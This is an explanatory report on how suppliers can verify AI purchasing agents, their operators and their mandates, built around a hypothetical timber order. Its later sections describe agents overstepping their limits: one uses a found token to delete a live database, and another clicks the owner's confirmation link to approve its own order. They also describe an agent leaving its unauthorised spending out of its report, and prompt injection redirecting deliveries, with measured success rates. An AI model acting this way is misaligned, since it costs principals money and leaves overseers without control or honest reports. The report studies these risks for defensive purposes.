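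Under AP2, the merchant checks the mandate for the goods. The company that supplies the payment details checks a second mandate, for the payment, which contains the amount. The card network, if there is one, checks the payment mandate too. One business may play several roles if it takes on the duties of each. A supplier that extends its own credit would therefore have to check the $5,000 cap itself, since nobody else in the transaction would.

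AP2 also lets an agent provider sign a mandate instead of the user, if the provider is on a list that the merchant trusts. The supplier then has the software company's word that the building firm agreed. That may be enough for a $40 purchase, but for $8,000 on credit the supplier might want the firm's own signature, because the firm and the software company could end up on opposite sides of a dispute.

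**KYA-OS**, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's framework, covers permission in general, not just checkouts. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, which has its own keys and doesn't depend on a single central registry. It also carries a delegation credential, which sets out what the principal has allowed. Two companies can check each other's agents without any earlier arrangement, so a supplier can check an agent from a buyer it has never heard of.

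A supplier would need to ask which level of KYA-OS an agent supports. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three. The first relies on existing sign-in systems, so that companies can start at once. The second adds delegation credentials and revocation, and the third adds permanent audit records. An operator that supports only the first level could truthfully advertise support for KYA-OS, even though its customers would have no standard way to cancel a permission. The foundation reports early demonstrations in which agents bought goods for consumers, but gives no figures on how many companies use the framework.

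For the timber order, AP2 would give the supplier better evidence because it ties the firm's approval to a specific list of goods at a specific price, and both sides keep signed receipts. KYA-OS fits better when an agent does something other than buy, such as applying for a trade account or changing a delivery address.

The **FIDO Alliance** is an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. With a passkey, a phone or laptop holds a private key and signs with it only after the owner unlocks the device, usually with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The alliance is now working on the related problem of how to show that a person approved what an agent is about to do. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, calls for human authorisation and limits that others can verify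 cryptographically. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, points out that today's payment systems are designed for a person to be present at checkout and offer little support for lasting, machine-readable consent.

FIDO's work doesn't really compete with AP2. Google gave AP2 to the alliance in April 2026, and in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* it presented the transfer as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. A verified approval would strengthen the weakest part of an AP2 mandate, the moment when the owner agrees to it. But even a fingerprint would prove only that the owner approved the text on the screen, which they may not have read.

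These standards are at an early stage. *AP2*, a page by Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, rated adoption of the protocol as "early pilots" in late July 2026 and found no sign that it was rising. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and is still asking for comments. A supplier that required a mandate today would probably receive very few orders from agents.

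### Agents that look like the customer

All of these protocols depend on the agent identifying itself, and many agents won't. Some run in a browser on the operator's servers and can sign their requests. Others work in the user's browser, where the user is already logged in, so the website receives the same cookies, account name and device details as it would from the person. Loosemore's briefing treats this as a basic uncertainty in planning for agents. Software can sometimes infer from unusual clicking that a machine is at work, but it can't reliably establish whether the customer gave permission.

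If the building firm has an account on the supplier's website, its owner could log in and tell a browser agent to order the timber. The supplier would see a regular customer placing an order, with no signature or mandate to check and no reason to ask for either. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an unsigned message reveals nothing about its sender, who may be a person or a machine, honest or not.

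Loosemore replies that an organisation should limit the action itself, whoever performs it. If an agent does present evidence, the organisation should check it and keep a record. For anything with serious consequences, it should also apply a spending cap, ask the customer for fresh confirmation, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. He advises treating a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human pressed the button. The briefing is mainly about consumers and public services, though he thinks much of it also applies between businesses.

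The supplier could, for example, hold any credit order above $2,000 until somebody at the building firm confirms it. It then wouldn't need to know whether a person or an agent placed the order. The rule would catch an agent that misread a quantity, an employee who typed an extra zero, and a thief with the firm's password.

An agent that runs in the owner's browser may also be able to open the owner's email, so it could approve its own request by clicking a confirmation link sent there. A phone call to a number already on file is safer. The $2,000 limit also has to apply to the account's running total, or five $1,600 orders would go through without a call.

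The rule also delays honest customers who place their own orders. If the supplier takes 1,000 credit orders a month and 40 exceed the limit, five-minute calls would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a month. That seems reasonable for control over the orders that could cause serious losses. With a limit of $100, the supplier might have to call almost every customer, and it would be simpler to stop taking orders online.

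Loosemore's reply seems right but incomplete. It works today, before anyone adopts a standard, and it makes mistakes smaller and easier to reverse. But when an order goes wrong, the supplier still won't know whether software was involved or who ran it. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the briefing's diagram of the checks for declared agents, which gives the rule "No signature, no entry". A website can only apply that rule to software it recognises as software, so it would turn away an agent that declares itself without a signature but admit one that passes for the customer. A strict entry rule may therefore encourage operators to build agents that pass for customers.

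### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The user's own browser connects to Amazon while logged in to the user's account.

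Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to identify Comet's AI assistant in its user-agent string, the text that tells a website which browser and version is visiting. Amazon could have used that identification to recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

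In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon's password-protected pages while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". A mandate records that the customer has authorised the agent, but it can't show that the website has agreed to deal with agents.

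On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set that order aside. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win on the computer fraud laws because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the help of Perplexity's tool. (The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law.) Retail Insight Network reports that the court also found that the remaining tests for a temporary order, including the public interest, favoured Perplexity.

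Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the computer fraud law. But the judges limited it to the facts before them, and it concerned a temporary order, not the whole lawsuit. The reasoning might not protect an agent that runs in a browser on its operator's servers, because the operator's machines would then be connecting to the store. If courts do draw that line, the law will give the most protection to the agents that websites find hardest to identify.

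Better technology wouldn't have prevented this dispute. A Web Bot Auth signature would have identified the assistant far more reliably than a user-agent string, which is easy to fake. But Amazon had already said it would not authorise the assistant when Perplexity refused to identify it even with a user-agent string, and a signature would only have made the blocking more accurate. Operators have a reason to sign when identified agents get something in return, such as access, higher spending limits or fewer confirmation calls. The supplier can offer this by shipping a $4,000 order at once when a signed mandate covers it, and holding any unsigned order above $2,000 until someone at the firm confirms it by phone.

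## Linking an AI agent to the business responsible for it

Even if the signatures on the $8,000 order and the mandate authorizing it are valid, the supplier still needs a reason to believe that the keys belong to the building firm and its agent. A KYB check won't provide one, because it examines the firm, not the order.

Somebody therefore has to check the firm and the key together and vouch for the link between them. Baselayer's agent product is meant to do this. Proof and Enigma, two American verification companies, announced a similar service in July 2026, and the identity-checking company Shufti followed in October.

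### From the agent to a person with authority

Four links connect the agent to somebody who can commit the firm's money.

| Link | What the supplier needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to operator | Who runs the software that sent the order | A thief has copied the agent's credential |
| Operator to principal | Which customer the software company was acting for | The software names the wrong customer, or one that cancelled in the spring |
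| Principal to registered company | Which legal entity the customer is, and whether it still exists | The company is an empty shell, or closed after the credential was issued |
| Company to authorised person | Who approved the agent, and whether they had the power to | An employee set it up without authority |

Writing the agent's public key into a credential makes a stolen copy useless, as it does with a mandate. This protection fails if the thief also has the private key, or if someone at the firm borrows the owner's laptop. A proposal submitted to the IETF would add a marker showing who operated a credential, because today's records show where the key is kept but not who used it. The marker wouldn't stop a thief, but it could help settle a dispute about whether the owner or the agent placed the order.

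A shell company is harder to deal with because every link may be sound. The company exists, the agent acts for it, and its only director approved the order, but it has no money. The credential can be accurate and the supplier will still lose $8,000, so the supplier needs the credit checks as well. Honest firms can cause a similar problem if one company owns the vans and the yard while another, with no assets, signs the contracts.

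A credential can still look valid after the business it names has dissolved. If the issuer checks the building firm on 1 September and the firm dissolves on the 12th, a credential that lasts a month will still look valid when the order arrives on the 24th. A credential that lasts an hour is safer only if the issuer checks the register again before issuing each new one, because otherwise a credential issued on the 24th would still rely on the check from 1 September.

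The employee's authority is probably the hardest thing to establish from records. State filings may name a director, but they are unlikely to show how much a site manager can spend. DOME, a European marketplace for cloud services, describes the usual method as collecting PDF documents until the business relying on them is satisfied with the legal risk, which is slow and labor-intensive. Official European certificates of representation can help, but they tend to cover people with full powers to represent a company.

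In DOME's alternative, a company's legal representative signs a credential that gives an employee or contractor a restricted set of powers. The building firm's director could use something like this to let the site manager buy materials but not borrow money. The supplier would then have the firm's signed statement of what the manager may do, and wouldn't have to guess from a job title.

Small doubts about each link add up. If each of the four links were right 98% of the time (a hypothetical figure) and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 92% of the time, so roughly one order in 13 would have a broken link. Fraudsters also look for the weakest link, so the true error rate could be higher.

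*Agent Principal Binding* (Bu, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes rules to stop a combined result from being treated as stronger than the checks behind it. The rules also distinguish a failed check from one that the software skipped or couldn't run. The supplier would find "company verified, manager's authority unknown" much more useful than a green tick.

### What Baselayer's agent product does

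Baselayer describes its Know Your Agent product as a way to verify the people and businesses behind AI agents, so that the sites those agents visit know who they are dealing with. It is meant for organisations that give agents credentials and for sites that decide whether to accept agents.

1. An organisation submits a person's details together with those of the business that the person operates, as Baselayer's *Submit a consumer + business identity for verification* explains. For the timber order, this organisation might be the software company that rents the agent to the building firm.
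2. Baselayer checks the person, the business and the link between them. It calls the person the "operator" of the business, which has nothing to do with the operator of the agent. When the checks are finished, it returns one reference code for the person and another for the business.
3. The organisation requests a credential. It sends both codes, the agent's public key and the website where the agent will use the credential. According to Baselayer's *Mint a credential for a person as a business operator*, the company issues one only if it has verified the link between the person and the business.
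4. The agent presents the credential to the supplier, which checks Baselayer's signature and makes sure that the agent holds the matching private key.

The person and the business are separate entries because one person can run more than one business. The owner of the building firm, for example, might also run a roofing company that is close to bankruptcy. The organisation has to specify each time which business the owner is acting for, and Baselayer never infers it.

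There are two kinds of credential. The simpler one contains an identifier made for a single website, so the supplier could recognise a returning customer, but two suppliers couldn't match identifiers to find out that they shared a customer. The other also discloses chosen facts about the person and the business. The supplier would want the second kind before extending $8,000 in credit, since it needs to know whom to bill. The organisation can choose to send only hashes of the facts. A supplier that already had the owner's email address could hash its own copy and compare the two hashes.

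Baselayer uses a credential format that other companies can also adopt. The draft standard, *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026), lets the holder reveal some facts and withhold others. The issuer combines each fact with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The supplier hashes each fact it receives with its random number and looks for a match on the signed list. If the hashes did not include random numbers, the supplier could work out a withheld fact by hashing every likely answer.

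Baselayer ties each credential to one website as well as one key, so a credential made for one supplier wouldn't work at a competitor. Outdated information is a harder problem than theft. *Mint a credential for a person as themselves*, which covers people acting on their own account, describes credentials as short-lived reflections of the person's current verification and advises customers to create them when needed. If business credentials work the same way, their value after a business is dissolved depends on how quickly its verification reflects the change in the state register.

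The listed fields for a business credential include no spending limit or permitted actions. A supplier could therefore use the credential to identify whose agent sent an order, but would need a separate mandate to learn that the firm had set a $5,000 limit. The request also has no field for the owner's signature approving this particular agent. Baselayer may obtain that approval while verifying the owner, but a supplier should ask whether it does, because otherwise the supplier is relying on the software company to submit the right key.

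Baselayer doesn't explain in its documentation what evidence links a person to a business. The documentation also includes no price, no named users of the agent product and no indication of whether the product is in trial or on general sale.

The product also lets agents check which business runs a website. With Baselayer's *Mint a counterparty credential for a business's web domain*, a merchant can get a credential to publish on its own site. The domain has to match the one Baselayer has verified for that business, and the credential contains only facts from public records. This would protect the building firm from a fake timber merchant, which is a greater risk when no human looks at the shop before paying.

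### How the rival products compare

*Proof, Enigma link KYB to authorized people, AI agents with biometrics* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a partnership between Enigma, which sells data about American businesses, and Proof, which began as an online notary service and verifies people. Their credential links a checked business to an authorised person, whom Proof identifies by biometrics, and can extend that person's authorisation to an AI agent.

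Shufti's product covers more of the transaction. In its announcement, the company says the product will identify the agent, confirm that a real person authorised the action and check the agent's permissions (*Shufti Launches Know Your Agent to Verify AI Agent Identity*, IT Business Net, 2026). All claims about the product below are also Shufti's own.

| Link | Baselayer | Proof and Enigma | Shufti |
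|---|---|---|---|
| Is the company genuine? | KYB check | KYB check | KYB check, if the agent acts for a business |
| Is the person genuine? | Identity check | Biometric check | Identity check |
| Does the person act for the company? | Checks the link | Checks the link | Describes no separate check |
| Does the agent belong to them? | Ties the credential to the agent's key | Can extend the person's authorisation to an agent | Gives each agent its own revocable credential |

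Shufti connects each agent to a verified individual or a verified business, and lets its customers choose which checks to run. In the timber order, if the supplier only requires a verified individual, it could learn that the agent belongs to a real site manager without learning whether the manager can spend the firm's money. Baselayer and the Proof and Enigma partnership both make the link between the person and the business central to their products.

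Verifying a person's role doesn't fully establish what they can approve. A finance director can usually approve an $8,000 purchase but may need the board's consent for an $800,000 loan, and a credential with the title "finance director" is equally valid for both. Shufti addresses this with a mandate that it checks on every request. A bank could allow agents to pay approved billers but require another check before they add a new payee. For the supplier, this is the most useful part of the product, because it would catch a purchase over the firm's $5,000 limit.

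Shufti also recognises well-known agents by name, including OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, assesses unfamiliar ones by their behaviour, and gives every agent a trust score. But when many customers share an agent, the supplier can't learn who will pay for the timber just by recognising the agent. Shufti's announcement gives no error rates for the behavioural check or the score.

### Whether the building firm has to pay

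American law has allowed software to make contracts for more than 25 years. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human at either company looks at it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by software, if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

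A credential could be worth paying for as evidence that this condition is met. The model law attributes an electronic order to the building firm if it was the firm's act, and the supplier can prove this in any way, including by showing how well its security procedure works. If an impostor sent the order, the firm ordinarily owes nothing and the supplier bears the loss. If the firm's own agent sent it, a credential tied to the agent's key would be good evidence of that, and much better than a company name at the top of an email.

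The firm will usually have to pay when its agent, acting within its permission, makes a mistake such as misreading a quantity. A court might release the firm if the supplier knew or should have known about the mistake, for instance if a two-man firm had ordered enough timber for a housing estate. The model law has a special rule for people who make an error while dealing with another company's software and get no chance to correct it. That rule covers human errors, so it wouldn't obviously help a firm whose own software made the mistake.

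It is less clear whether the building firm is bound by an order above the agent's limit. Under ordinary agency law, an employee who exceeds their authority can still bind the business if the business itself led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee had that authority. A supplier that had read the $5,000 mandate could hardly claim to have believed that the agent could spend $8,000. A supplier that had seen only an identity credential with no limit on it would have a better argument. The building firm should therefore want every supplier to see its limits, but suppliers have a bad incentive to avoid learning them, because not knowing gives them some legal protection.

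Courts would have to apply these rules by analogy, because the American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The firm can also settle the question itself, since keeping the timber after learning what happened would normally count as accepting the order.

If the firm has dissolved or never existed, the authorised person matters more, because someone who makes a contract for a company they know doesn't exist can be personally liable for it. A credential that identifies a real person gives the supplier someone to pursue, although a fraudster careful enough to set up a fake company may also have used a fake identity.

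The best-known ruling on who pays for an AI system's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could book a full-price flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected that argument.

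*Moffatt* is good evidence that a company can't blame its software, but it is weak evidence for much else. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also gave wrong information rather than placing an order. Most importantly for the timber order, the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website and spoke for Air Canada, so the tribunal didn't have to choose between an operator and a principal with different interests.

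A few later developments bear on that choice:

- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against the company that supplied employers' screening software. The judge reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling let the case continue and didn't find Workday liable, but it shows that a software company may not be able to leave all the responsibility with its customers.
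- The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, which here would be the building firm. It has no force until a country enacts it.
- Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether they caused the harm or how much of the blame is theirs.
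- The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Perplexity treated the user as the party accessing Amazon's computers with Perplexity's tool. The judges were interpreting computer fraud law, but the same reasoning applied to a contract would make the order the building firm's.

On balance, the supplier's claim is mainly against the firm, which must then try to recover the money from the software company. The firm's chances depend on its contract with the software company, and such companies often limit their liability. If the firm rents the agent for $50 a month and the contract limits damages to a year's fees, the firm could recover at most $600 of an $8,000 mistake. If the software company negligently attached the wrong customer's name, the supplier might do better to sue it directly, since no customer agreed to the order.

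### Who verifies the verifier?

All of this depends on the company that issued the credential. Singal (2026) raised this problem in *Who verifies the verifier?*, an article about verifiable credentials and decentralised identity published on the day Baselayer announced its funding. A supplier that can't check the building firm probably can't check Baselayer either. The supplier loses one order if a single firm is bad, but if the issuer is careless or someone steals its signing key, every credential it has issued becomes suspect.

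Websites have dealt with this problem for decades, because browsers rely on outside companies to certify each site's identity. In 2011 hackers broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar had passed its audits. Browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

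Audits are still useful if they test whether credentials are accurate. European law requires companies that issue the highest grade of electronic certificate to be audited at least every two years. An auditor of agent credentials could check a sample to see whether each firm was still registered and whether each person really had the claimed authority. An audit that covered only the issuer's computer security would not detect false statements signed by an issuer with secure systems.

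Liability gives the issuer a reason to be careful between audits. The same European rules make those issuers pay for harm caused by their negligence, and presume they were negligent unless they prove otherwise. An American supplier would mostly depend on its contract with the issuer. Suppose it pays $2 a check for 1,000 checks a year, and the contract limits damages to a year's fees. The issuer would then owe at most $2,000 for a false credential that cost the supplier $8,000. Asking for a higher limit is an easy way to find out how confident the issuer is in its own checks.

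Supporters of open standards want the supplier to depend less on any one issuer. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes signed chains of delegation that don't rely on a central identity provider, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation is developing KYA-OS openly for a similar purpose. With a common format, the supplier can check the signatures itself and change issuers without replacing its software. Baselayer's use of a draft open format helps, but merchants publish its website credential at an address that includes Baselayer's name, so agents have to know to look for Baselayer's version.

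But an open format can't show whether a site manager has authority to buy timber. Someone still has to check, and once an issuer has signed the result, a careless check looks the same as a careful one. Website certificates are also recorded in public logs, where anyone can look for ones issued wrongly. Similar logs would be difficult to create for agents, because a public list of credentials tied to particular suppliers would reveal who buys from whom. The credentials that merchants publish about themselves would be easier to log, since they contain only public information.

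Competition could make issuers more careful if suppliers compare how often each issuer's customers turn out to be frauds and stop accepting credentials from the worst issuers. But if suppliers accept any credential with a valid signature, a fraudster only has to find the most lenient issuer. Issuers may also be paid by the organisations requesting credentials, which want their agents approved quickly. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities for the banks that paid them.

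Requiring credentials from two issuers adds less protection than it appears to, because issuers of business credentials use many of the same state registers and tax records. A shell company with clean paperwork will probably pass both checks. If each issuer missed one shell company in ten and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred, but with shared records the rate is probably higher. A supplier would learn more by combining one credential with a different kind of evidence, such as its own record of the firm's payments or a call to the firm's office. For a first order of $8,000 on credit, an issuer that accepts liability for most of that sum would be better protection than a second credential.

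## Why a verified AI agent can still do harm

A supplier that trusts an AI agent may believe that the agent is the one it claims to be, that somebody will answer for what it does, or that it will act as its principal wants. The checks on the business, the agent and the permission give evidence of the agent's identity and of who is responsible for it. They show very little about how it will behave, because they rely on facts from before it started work.

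A company credit card has the same limitation. The bank knows whose card it is, which company pays the bill and how much the holder can spend, but an employee can still use it to buy 40 office chairs in the wrong size. A mandate can rule out some mistakes in advance, but permission to buy up to $10,000 of timber still allows many orders the building firm wouldn't want.

### Four orders that pass the checks

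Suppose the building firm raises the cap in its mandate from $5,000 to $10,000. The $8,000 order is now within the limit, the signature is valid and the firm is real. The order can still go wrong in at least four ways.

The agent might misread the request. For example, the owner asks for decking boards, and the agent orders $8,000 of untreated timber that will rot outdoors. The order passes because the mandate allows timber. A mandate for "pressure-treated boards only" would prevent this mistake, but the owner would have to foresee it. The owner has the best chance of catching it by reading the list of goods before the order goes out.

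In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads so that it follows their instructions instead of its principal's. While comparing timber prices, the firm's agent might read a page with hidden text and then give the supplier a delivery address the firm has never used. The signature would still be valid, because it only exposes changes made after the agent signs. Listing the permitted delivery addresses in the mandate would expose the problem, as would having the supplier call the firm about any new address.

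The agent might also do the right task in a way its principal would forbid. Suppose the supplier emails the owner a confirmation link, and the agent clicks it to get the timber delivered by Friday. The goods and the price are right, and the owner might well have approved them, but the firm has lost the safeguard of the owner's confirmation without knowing it. A phone call to the owner would have prevented this, but no check on the firm, the key or the mandate would reveal it.

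Finally, the principal might be the fraudster. The firm's owners might plan to sell the timber and disappear, while their agent does what they ask. Only the business check could catch this, if another lender has reported the firm or the firm has applied to many lenders that week. An AI model may refuse to help with a fraud it recognises, but an order for timber on credit looks the same whether or not the buyer intends to pay.

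### How often a web page can redirect an agent

Developers now publish measurements of prompt injection. Anthropic reported four tests in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, mixed tasks | Up to 15 in each of 37 scenarios | 1.0% chance that at least one works | Not reported |
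| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
| Operating a computer's screen, attacker adapts | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Coding, stronger attacker adapts | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |

The browser test is the closest to shopping. Its safeguards scan what the agent reads for injected instructions, and separately block dangerous actions before they run. With both in place, none of the attacks worked in 110 scenarios. With a sample that size, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence. The testers had also developed these attacks against an older model.

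Anthropic considers the coding test far easier for the attacker than real conditions. The attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios that it later attacked, and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts unnoticed. Still, the result shows that a model that resists known attacks may not resist new ones. An earlier version of this attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%.

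The known attacks come from public competitions, run by the security company Gray Swan, to hijack leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of them. On the resulting benchmark, the best model from another developer was hijacked within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most of the others between 24% and 53% of the time. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper with researchers from British and American government institutes, so the benchmark isn't fully independent of the companies whose models it ranks. Anthropic also chose which results to publish. Even so, differences in setup alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

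Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version, but the problem remains. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model resisted attacks well when they were typed directly into a chat, but less well when they came through tools and outside content, which a shopping agent reads constantly.

A low failure rate also matters more for AI agents than for human buyers, because one page can attack every agent that reads it. Known attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. If 100,000 agents with that weakness read a page with injected text, about 100 would obey it. At $8,000 each, their orders would total $800,000, and all of them could carry valid signatures.

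### Experiments with agents that buy and sell

Agents can also make poor purchases without being hijacked. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents ordered food for customers and others represented restaurants. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. Some restaurants also tried to manipulate these agents with persuasion, fake credentials or prompt injection. With several models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o, prompt injection sent every payment to the restaurant that used it, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the tactics.

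No security check would detect the agent's bias towards the first offer, because the agent buys real timber from an honest supplier and stays within the cap. The building firm still pays more than it needs to. Newer models may well be less biased, but the firm would have to compare prices itself to find out.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents negotiated consumer purchases with each other, and the buyers' agents sometimes ignored their budgets and made purchases the user couldn't afford. Telling an agent to stay within a limit is therefore a poor substitute for enforcing the limit with other software.

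*Agentic Commerce World* (2026) builds that kind of enforcement into its market. In its opening example, a shopper will pay at most $100 for a grinder and the seller wants at least $90, but neither knows the other's limit. Their agents can only propose actions, and a shared platform checks each proposal and lets only authorised ones take effect. The paper's benchmark includes 200 tasks across ten kinds of commerce. It finds that checking only a transaction's outcome can miss errors made along the way. Such a check would miss the error of the agent that clicked its own confirmation link, because the firm still gets the right timber at the right price.

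Another way to catch errors is to check an agent's claims against records kept by someone else. *BazaarBench* (2026) does this in a simulated second-hand market, where agents work under deadline pressure and sometimes receive hostile instructions. It checks their statements against records of who owns an item, what condition it is in and whether its owner has already promised it to another buyer. A timber supplier could likewise check a claim such as "same address as last time" against its own order history.

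### Losses without an attacker

The clearest documented loss involves an accounting agent at a financial services company. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The company had given the agent permission to read and change its billing databases to fix discrepancies in the ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to repair the record, making over 15,000 paid requests to other software in less than an hour. The bill was about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

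Nobody had attacked the agent or stolen its credentials, and an identity check would have passed every request. The report doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the details. Accidental loops are an old and common programming error, but this agent could spend money while stuck in one.

In April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that the agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by itself. By chance, it found a token in an unrelated file, which gave it access to PocketOS's account with its cloud provider, and it used that access to delete the storage that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.

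The cloud provider's check worked as designed. The token was genuine and allowed the deletion, but the provider couldn't see that nobody had meant the agent to have it. Brinsa objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the people who left the token in a file and gave it so much power. That seems fair, and it suggests an easy precaution for the building firm, which is to keep its bank login out of any folder that its ordering agent can open.

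An agent may not report everything it did. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. A firm that relies on its agent's summary of the week's purchases could miss unauthorized spending of real money in the same way.

It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model got around restrictions to reach a user's goal in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An agent may need dozens of responses to complete one order, so the rate per order could be higher. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards off, went beyond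 the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a security test, affecting real people and organisations. That test is a poor guide to timber orders, but it shows that a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

### What limits the damage

Spending caps limit how much each mistake costs, though they don't prevent mistakes. The accounting agent's requests cost a little over $3 each, so a cap on single payments would have let them all through. A $500 cap on total spending would have stopped the loop after about 150 requests, probably in about half a minute. Software outside the agent has to enforce the cap by refusing the next payment, because a dashboard alert would have depended on someone noticing it.

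A spending cap is hard to set well for a business with irregular purchases. If a firm usually buys $1,500 of materials a week but occasionally needs $8,000, a cap that allows the large order also allows an $8,000 mistake in a quiet week. The firm can instead keep the cap at $2,000 and have a person raise it for a particular job.

**Fresh confirmation** by a person can catch wrong goods or a strange delivery address if that person checks the actual order. When the supplier calls the firm, it should read out its own record of the goods, quantity and address, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. An owner who has approved 200 correct orders is unlikely to check the next one carefully, so it makes sense to call only about unusual orders. A call won't stop a fraudulent firm, because its owners will confirm the order.

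**Action checks** examine what an agent is about to do and can stop it. Bay, a Tel Aviv start-up that announced its product in November 2026, sells software that does this. Dina (2026) reports in *Bay raises $50m for AI agent security after nine months in stealth* that Bay compares each proposed action with everything the agent has done in the session, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. The founders got the idea when one of their own coding agents tried to open a cloud system to the internet to finish a legitimate test. The agent had permission to do this.

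A check like this could catch the redirected timber order, because the session would show that the new delivery address came from a web page and not from the owner. It might also catch an agent clicking a confirmation link meant for a human. It would be less likely to catch the untreated boards, unless it had information about decking.

Bay says Fortune 100 companies tripled their use of autonomous agents with its product. It hasn't named the companies or explained how it measured the increase, and more use of agents isn't evidence of fewer accidents. A buyer would want to know how many harmful actions the product misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic's browser test is better evidence that action checks can work, since successful attacks fell from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and combined the action check with a scan of what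 the agent read.

Whoever runs the agent also runs these checks. The supplier receives only the finished order and can't see the session that produced it. The supplier could ask the firm's software company whether it checks the agent's actions, and offer more credit if the answer is yes, but it would be taking the company's word.

**Records** help establish afterwards what went wrong. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The access token that allowed the purchase may date from weeks earlier, when the user gave the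 agent general permission to shop.

The article in effect proposes a separate mandate for each task, which the user approves and the provider signs. The shop could then refuse the sale because the mandate for this task would rule out a purchase. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

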